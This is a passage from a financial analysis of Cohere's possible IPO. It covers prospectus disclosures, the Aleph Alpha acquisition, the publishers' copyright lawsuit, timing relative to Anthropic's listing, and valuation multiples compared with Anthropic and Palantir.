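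The confidential review takes longer. If Cohere submitted its first draft in early December, it would get comments around New Year and might finish answering them in February or March. By then regulators would expect audited accounts for 2026, which companies usually need two or three months to complete. The earliest realistic date for a listing is about spring 2027, unless a draft is already under review.

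### What Cohere would have to explain

A prospectus carries more legal risk than a memo. Investors who buy shares in the offering can sue the company over a false or misleading statement in it, and can often sue the directors and the banks too. Lawyers for all three would therefore check every number.

ARR would get particular attention. The press has called Cohere's past figures both annualised revenue and ARR, so Cohere would have to pick one definition and apply it to every year it shows. Its 2025 figure might then differ from $240 million. The SEC normally publishes its comment letters and the company's answers some weeks after a review ends, so if Cohere lists in New York, outsiders may be able to read how closely the SEC questioned it about ARR.

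Acquisitions could delay the filing. Rieger counts four in 2026, all in Europe, which must include deals that hadn't closed, such as Aleph Alpha. Under American rules, a company generally has to include separate audited accounts for a business it has bought if the purchase is large enough, usually more than 20% of the buyer's size. Aleph Alpha has little revenue but could still pass that threshold, because one of the tests compares the purchase price with the buyer's total assets, which for a private company can be far below its valuation. If Cohere had $2 billion of assets before a deal, anything costing more than $400 million would pass.

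Aleph Alpha also brings contracts with the German federal government and the state of Baden-Württemberg, according to Digital Journal. Cohere would have to separate that revenue from its own growth. It should also say whether those customers can leave now that a Canadian company is buying their supplier, because government contracts often include a change-of-ownership clause.

Dealings with shareholders get closer scrutiny in a prospectus than in ordinary accounts. An American company has to describe any deal above $120,000 with a holder of more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. For a foreign private issuer, the rules presume that a holder of 10% has significant influence. Schwarz's $600 million would buy about 2.4% of Cohere at the Series E price, which is below both thresholds. But Schwarz was already a backer of Aleph Alpha and could receive more Cohere shares through the merger.

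Schwarz would be hard to leave out, whatever the size of its stake, because its cloud unit will sell the merged company's planned product for regulated organisations as a hosted service (SiliconANGLE, 2026). An investor would want to know who sets the price and whether either company has promised the other a minimum payment. Forge's list of Cohere's investors also includes the venture arms of Cisco and Salesforce, so there may be more such relationships than public announcements show.

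The Canadian government has even more roles. According to Soltys, Lucy Hargreaves of the policy group Build Canada has pointed out that Ottawa is starting to own, fund, buy from and regulate the same businesses. She has a point, although reviewing the prospectus would be a provincial job. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, also joined the federal task force on AI strategy in 2025, according to BetaKit's *Cohere’s new CFO on carving out space in a crowded AI market*, which also mentions a non-binding agreement to explore using Cohere's tools in the public service.

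The Canadian government can't have been a very large customer in September 2025, when Gomez said that 85% to 90% of Cohere's revenue came from outside Canada. That left at most 15% for all Canadian buyers, including RBC and Bell. A prospectus would show how much that has changed since the government became a shareholder.

The conditions attached to public money matter more to an investor, because they will cost Cohere money whether or not sales grow. A prospectus would have to set out Cohere's promises on jobs and computing, and what happens if it breaks them. It would also have to explain the older subsidy, which the Government of Canada (2025) described as up to C$240 million towards a C$725 million project. At least C$485 million must therefore come from elsewhere, and investors would need to know how much of that Cohere owes. Companies normally have to file their most important contracts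 with the prospectus, though they can black out sensitive parts, so an IPO might reveal the federal investment terms that opposition politicians have been asking to see.

### The publishers' copyright suit

Cohere would also have to describe a lawsuit over the articles used to train its models and the answers the models produce. Fourteen news and magazine publishers sued it in a New York federal court in February 2025. They include Condé Nast, The Atlantic, Forbes and The Guardian (Tobitt, 2025, *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*).

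The publishers claim that Cohere directly infringed their copyright, both by training on their articles and by producing text that copies them. The copies include what they call "substitutive summaries", which are so detailed that a reader has no need to open the original. The publishers also argue that Cohere is responsible when its users infringe, because it encouraged or contributed to the copying. Their more unusual trademark claims concern "hallucinated" articles, which the model invented and presented under a publisher's name, as Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) explains.

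Cohere denies the allegations. In 2025 it asked the judge, Colleen McMahon, to dismiss much of the case, but not the claim about training. On the summaries, it relied on the rule that copyright protects how a writer expresses facts, not the facts themselves. It argued that its model "incorporates the abstracted facts into new and original sentences" and that any copying of the publishers' wording was minimal. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), a post on a legal blog, quotes this argument from Cohere's court filing.

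McMahon rejected the whole motion on 13 November 2025. She found that the publishers, who had given examples of Cohere's output, had adequately alleged that the output was "quantitatively and qualitatively similar" to their articles. She also let the trademark claims and the claims about users' copying go ahead, as Bloomberg Law's *Condé Nast Copyright Lawsuit Over Cohere’s AI Training Advances* (2025) reports. The News/Media Alliance, the publishers' trade association, welcomed the decision as a "first step towards justice".

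The ruling was a setback for Cohere, but the judge did not find that the company broke the law. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. Cohere can still win by showing that the examples are unrepresentative or that its use of the articles was fair.

A schedule from April 2026 gives both sides until 18 December to ask for summary judgment, in which a judge decides some or all of a case without a trial, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* (2026). They must also submit a joint trial plan by then. Judges often take months to rule on summary judgment requests, so a prospectus in the first half of 2027 would probably have to describe the case as unresolved.

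If Cohere loses, American law generally allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work registered in time, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. That is $750,000 to $150 million for every 1,000 articles. The upper figure is more than half of the $280 million in gross profit that Cohere would earn in a year at September's ARR. Settlements tend to be nearer the bottom of the range. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, or about $3,000 a book. At that rate, 1,000 articles would cost Cohere $3 million.

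A court order could hurt Cohere more than damages would. If Cohere had to stop using a model trained on the publishers' articles, it would have to retrain the model and replace the copies on customers' own servers. The claims about output also concern retrieval-augmented generation, the method Cohere sells to businesses. ChatGPT Is Eating the World calls the case important partly for this reason. The claim about training affects every customer, but a bank that searches its own contracts has little to fear from the claims about output, because the model is summarising the bank's documents and not a newspaper's.

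### List soon or wait?

Anthropic's debut is the best argument for Cohere to list quickly. According to BNN Bloomberg, investors said on 6 November that a backlash against AI might keep Anthropic from listing that month. Two weeks later it completed the largest IPO in history and ended its first day worth nearly $1.3 trillion. Gomez congratulated Anthropic on X, writing that "a very successful IPO is good for everyone", but added that he hoped it would support a healthy community of competitors.

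He may be right that investors are now more willing to look at AI developers. But the "pure play" argument he made in 2025 has weakened, because anyone who wants shares in an AI developer can now buy Anthropic's, or those of Zhipu and MiniMax, which are listed in Hong Kong. Cohere would have to offer something narrower, such as a bet on governments and banks wanting AI that they control. Some investors would like that, but probably fewer than would have bought shares in the first AI developer to reach the market.

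A possible OpenAI listing is another reason for Cohere to hurry. OpenAI was still private when Anthropic listed, and Forge includes it among private companies exploring an IPO, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Rieger notes that some analysts think traders sold other technology shares to buy Anthropic's. An OpenAI listing could have the same effect, and Cohere would rather not sell shares in the same month.

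Staff would also benefit from a listing. Many start-up employees take part of their pay in shares, which they can't easily sell while the company is private. The October 2025 tender gave Cohere's staff a chance to sell, but at a valuation of about $7 billion and at a time the company chose. After an IPO, employees usually have to wait about six months and can then sell whenever they like. Cohere could instead hold another tender, and it would probably find buyers, since new investors are paying roughly three times the 2025 price.

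Companies usually list because they need more money than private investors will give them, and Cohere has just shown that it can raise billions privately. The Series E also brings less scrutiny than a listing would, since investors can study the accounts without competitors seeing them. This private funding is probably the main reason Cohere can delay a listing, but it doesn't justify a long delay, because some of the money arrives in stages and Cohere's computing commitments will use up a lot of it.

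Share prices fell sharply in late November, the day after Anthropic began trading, and the market entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent high. Rieger attributes the fall partly to worry about inflation and about how much companies are spending on AI infrastructure. A company that lists in a falling market may have to accept a lower price than its last private investors paid. That would embarrass Cohere and be worse for Ottawa, which would have to explain a loss on an investment only months old.

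Cohere would compare poorly with Anthropic in any market, because investors reading both prospectuses would see that Anthropic was far larger and growing faster. Futurum's *Cohere Acquires Aleph Alpha* argues that neither Cohere nor Aleph Alpha had the scale to compete with the biggest platforms alone, and treats the merger as part of a shake-out among smaller AI developers. If that is right, Cohere would do better to list after the merger has produced some results. If it listed now, investors would have to trust a plan for combining companies in several countries.

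There is also a technical reason to wait for the 2026 accounts. The surge at the end of 2025 raised the yearly growth rate that Cohere announced in October, but it drops out of the year-on-year comparison in December. If ARR keeps growing at about 18% a quarter, the next yearly growth rate will be much lower, while recognised revenue, which lags behind ARR, will look strong.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) | Growth |
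|---|---|---|---|
| ARR at the end of the year | $240 million | $470 million | About 95% |
| Recognised revenue for the year | $120 million | $340 million | About 185% |

Cohere's first prospectus with full 2026 accounts could therefore show audited revenue almost tripling, even though ARR growth had slowed. A year later, revenue growth would have fallen towards ARR growth, and the accounts would no longer look so strong. If Cohere wants to list with flattering accounts, the best time is between spring and autumn 2027.

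For now, Cohere has more reason to wait than to list. It has money and a way for employees to sell shares, and it would struggle to describe its business clearly while the Aleph Alpha deal is still open. The case for listing would be stronger if OpenAI set a date for its own listing, or if Cohere's spending on computing outpaced its sales. The first sign that Gomez had changed his mind would be Cohere hiring banks to run an offering, which reporters often hear about months before a prospectus appears.

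## What price the revenue supports

Investors who can't value a company on its profits often use a revenue multiple, which is the valuation divided by yearly revenue or ARR. At the price of its October 2026 funding round, Cohere's multiple is 51 if the valuation excludes the new money and 64 if it includes it. Anthropic is growing faster, but its multiple is about 32 on the most comparable basis.

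### Why some revenue is worth more

Growth usually affects the multiple most. Suppose three companies each have ARR of $100 million, buyers will pay 10 times ARR at that time for any of them in three years, and investors want to earn 20% a year until then.

| Yearly growth | ARR in three years | Value in three years | Price worth paying now | Multiple now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $173 million | $1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | 10 |
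| 50% | $338 million | $3.4 billion | $2.0 billion | 20 |
| 100% | $800 million | $8.0 billion | $4.6 billion | 46 |

Margin matters because only the revenue left after delivery costs can pay for research or become profit. Before Anthropic's IPO, PitchBook estimated that its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion required gross margins of 40–50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. With a margin below 35%, the fair value would be 70–81% lower. The value falls by more than the margin does, probably because research and other costs stay the same while gross profit shrinks.

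Revenue is also worth more if it lasts. A company that loses 30% of its revenue each year has to replace that amount before it can grow. Cohere's multi-year contracts should help it retain revenue, though its renewal rate isn't public.

### Before and after the new money

Chadwick confirmed that Cohere's $20.5 billion valuation is pre-money, according to 财联社's *英伟达站台参投，加拿大AI新贵估值突破200亿美元* (2026) ("Nvidia backs Canadian AI upstart as its valuation passes $20 billion"). If Cohere raises the full amount, its post-money valuation would be $25.5 billion (C$35.7 billion), which Forge already lists as its last known valuation.

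The two valuations differ by the $5 billion in cash that a full round would add to a business investors valued at $20.5 billion. The new investors would own 19.6% of the company ($5 billion ÷ $25.5 billion). Dividing by the pre-money figure would wrongly give 24%.

Mixing the two also distorts how much the company's value has grown. Cohere was worth about $7 billion in September 2025, probably including the money it raised then. The 3.6-fold rise from $7 billion to $25.5 billion includes the new investors' cash. To see how the existing shares did, an analyst should compare the old post-money figure with the new pre-money one, which gives a 2.9-fold rise if Cohere issued few other shares in between. Bloomberg's statement that the value had roughly tripled, which Dina repeats, is therefore right.

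### Cohere's multiple

Investors valued Cohere at about $7 billion in September 2025, when its ARR was about $150 million, so they paid about 47 times ARR. That was still Cohere's latest valuation when the memo became public in February 2026. Dividing it by ARR of $240 million gives a multiple of 29, which is too low because the valuation and the ARR come from different dates.

The table uses the October 2026 valuations. The middle row is the estimate of $400 million that follows from Cohere's published growth rate.

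| ARR in September 2026 | Multiple at $20.5 billion (pre-money) | Multiple at $25.5 billion (post-money) |
|---|---|---|
| $350 million | 59 | 73 |
| $400 million | 51 | 64 |
| $450 million | 46 | 57 |

A $50 million error in the ARR changes the multiple by 5 to 9 points, less than the 13-point gap between the two valuations in the middle row. Cohere's post-money multiple rose from about 47 to 64 in a year, even though its growth had slowed. So investors must have become more optimistic about Cohere's future, more willing to pay for AI companies in general, or both.

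### What the stock market pays for Anthropic

Press reports gave two very different values for Anthropic at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November, though both were based on the same closing price of $97.17 a share. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put the value at $1.3 trillion, and *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) put it at about $1.75 trillion.

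The reports count different shares. The lower value covers the roughly 13.2 billion shares that exist. The higher one is "fully diluted", so it also counts shares that employees and others may receive later, about 18 billion in total. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found the same problem before the IPO, when a single price range led to headlines ranging from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. Financial data providers normally report the lower value, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

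The table shows Anthropic's market value at several share prices, with the multiple of its annualised third-quarter revenue ($68 billion) in brackets. Where the press gave no market value, the table uses one calculated from the share counts above.

| Date | Share price | Existing shares only | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November (IPO price) | $83 | $1.1 trillion (16) | $1.5 trillion (22) |
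| 19 November (first close) | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion (19) | $1.75 trillion (26) |
| Late November (low) | $73.85 | $0.98 trillion (14) | $1.3 trillion (20) |
| 3 December | $119 to $121.50 | $1.57 trillion (23) | $2.2 trillion (32) |

The IPO price comes from Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, and the late-November low from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The lower value for 3 December comes from 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* ("Anthropic shares rise 6.3% to a record high", 2026) and the higher from ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). They differ because they are from different times of day.

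The fully diluted column is the better comparison for Cohere because private companies' valuations normally include employees' options. Anthropic's market value also includes the cash from its IPO, so it should be compared with Cohere's post-money valuation. On that basis, Cohere is valued at 64 times ARR and Anthropic at 32 times revenue, which makes Cohere twice as expensive. Using Anthropic's first-day multiple of 19 would wrongly make Cohere look more than three times as expensive.

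Cohere's higher margin doesn't explain the gap. At September's ARR, Cohere would earn $280 million of gross profit in a year, and the post-money price is 91 times that. Anthropic's third-quarter margin was at least 42%, so its price is at most 77 times gross profit.

Palantir, an American company that sells data software to governments and large businesses, traded at around 55 times revenue in about September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO could break SpaceX’s record. Should it?*, a blog post by the broker Vested Finance. That makes Cohere's price look less unusual, but such multiples usually use revenue from the past 12 months. Cohere's recognised revenue for the year to September was perhaps $280 million, which makes even its pre-money valuation about 73 times revenue. Palantir is also profitable and much larger. Vested Finance warns that multiples show "what people were willing to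 pay, not what they should pay", and Palantir's own price may be too high.

### The revenue Cohere would need by 2029

The finance professor Aswath Damodaran argues that investors price AI developers on measures such as run rates instead of valuing them. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026), he mentions his earlier method of working backwards from a company's price to the revenue that would justify it.

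The same approach works for Cohere. Suppose that in September 2029 buyers will pay 15 times ARR, a high multiple for a software company but far below today's:

ARR needed = value required in 2029 ÷ 15

Yearly growth needed = (ARR needed ÷ $400 million)^(1/3) − 1

| Value required in 2029 | ARR needed | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20.5 billion (today's pre-money price) | $1.4 billion | 51% |
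| $25.5 billion (today's post-money price) | $1.7 billion | 62% |
| $44.1 billion (post-money price plus 20% a year) | $2.9 billion | 94% |

If Cohere has spent the new money by 2029, an investor in the October round breaks even at the second row. If Cohere still had the $5 billion, the first row would be enough. But investors taking this much risk want more than their money back, and one who wants a return of 20% a year needs the third row.

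Growth of 94% a year is roughly Cohere's pace in the first nine months of 2026. Cohere would have to keep that up for three years while becoming more than seven times as large. If growth instead slowed from 94% in the first year to 60% in the second and 40% in the third, ARR would reach about $1.7 billion. That would be an excellent result for the company, but investors would only roughly break even.

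These results depend heavily on the assumed multiple. At 10 times ARR, Cohere would have to grow 85% a year for its investors to break even, and at 20 times it would need only 47%. A multiple of 15 is generous, because buyers would be paying 60 times profit if Cohere eventually kept 25 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit. At that multiple, issuing 10% more shares would raise the growth needed to break even from 62% to 67% a year.

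The calculation is useful despite its uncertain inputs, because an investor can compare the growth it requires with the growth Cohere reports each quarter. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, is sceptical of such calculations for companies this new because "the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics", and he is right that nobody knows what buyers will pay in 2029.

### Reasons to pay more

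One argument for a high price is scarcity. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply. He has an interest in saying so, because OpenAI plans to list in 2027, but some evidence supports him. JPMorgan estimates that funds would buy $12.7 billion of Anthropic's shares if it joined the Nasdaq 100 index in December, according to ABC Bourse. Some of those funds would have to buy at any price. Cohere's shares are scarcer still, since few companies outside the United States and China develop large models. But scarcity can raise a price without improving the business, and it will fade as more developers list.

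Sovereign demand is a better argument. A government that won't depend on an American supplier can't use Anthropic's models, however good they are, so it might stay with Cohere for many years, which would justify a higher multiple. But Cohere's public agreements with governments have brought in little known revenue so far. At Anthropic's multiple of 32, Cohere would need ARR of about $800 million to be worth $25.5 billion. An investor in the October round is in effect paying for $400 million of ARR that Cohere has yet to win.

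Strategic investors that resell Cohere's products, such as Schwarz and Bell, could help it win some of that. But strategic investors also have reasons to accept a high share price. Schwarz wants customers for its cloud, Nvidia sells chips, and the Canadian government wants jobs and computing in Canada. So the price they agreed to is weaker evidence of what an investor who cared only about the return would pay. Oreskovic reports that Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares to strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, but that they paid the same $83 IPO price as everyone else.

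### Reasons to pay less

The main argument for a discount is that Cohere is growing more slowly than a much larger competitor. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, according to Sacra, while Cohere's ARR grew to about 2.65 times its previous level. Cohere's small size also adds risk, because it has less revenue to spread its training costs over and would suffer more from losing one large customer. Slower growth and greater risk would normally mean a lower multiple than Anthropic's, but Cohere's is twice as high. Sovereign demand may justify part of that gap, but probably not all of it on the evidence so far.

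The headline valuation may also overstate what Cohere's ordinary shares are worth. Private investors often negotiate a liquidation preference, which lets them recover their money before ordinary shareholders receive anything if someone buys the company. The shares that Anthropic sold in May 2026, for example, had a preference equal to the amount invested, according to Forge Global.

Cohere hasn't published the terms of its new shares. If the new investors have the same right, they would get their $5 billion back even if the company were later sold for only $10 billion, leaving $5 billion for everyone else. Without it, their 19.6% stake would bring them about $2 billion, and everyone else would share about $8 billion. Investors with this protection can pay more per share than an employee's ordinary shares are worth, but the headline valuation is calculated as if every share were worth the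 same. The protection normally ends when a company lists, so it matters most if the company does badly.

Anthropic's price could also be a poor guide. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* that the research firm New Constructs thinks the company may be worth only $144 billion. That is about twice Anthropic's yearly revenue, and at that multiple Cohere would be worth less than $1 billion. Stock market investors disagree, but their views have also changed quickly. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 60% between their late-November low and 3 December.

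Cohere's valuation hasn't changed since October only because few people trade its shares. Forge describes trading as "limited" and gives no market price of its own. A new tender offer for employees' shares would be a useful test of the valuation, particularly if the buyers were funds with no other business with Cohere. They would be buying ordinary shares, probably without a liquidation preference, so a price near that of the October round would be good evidence for the valuation.
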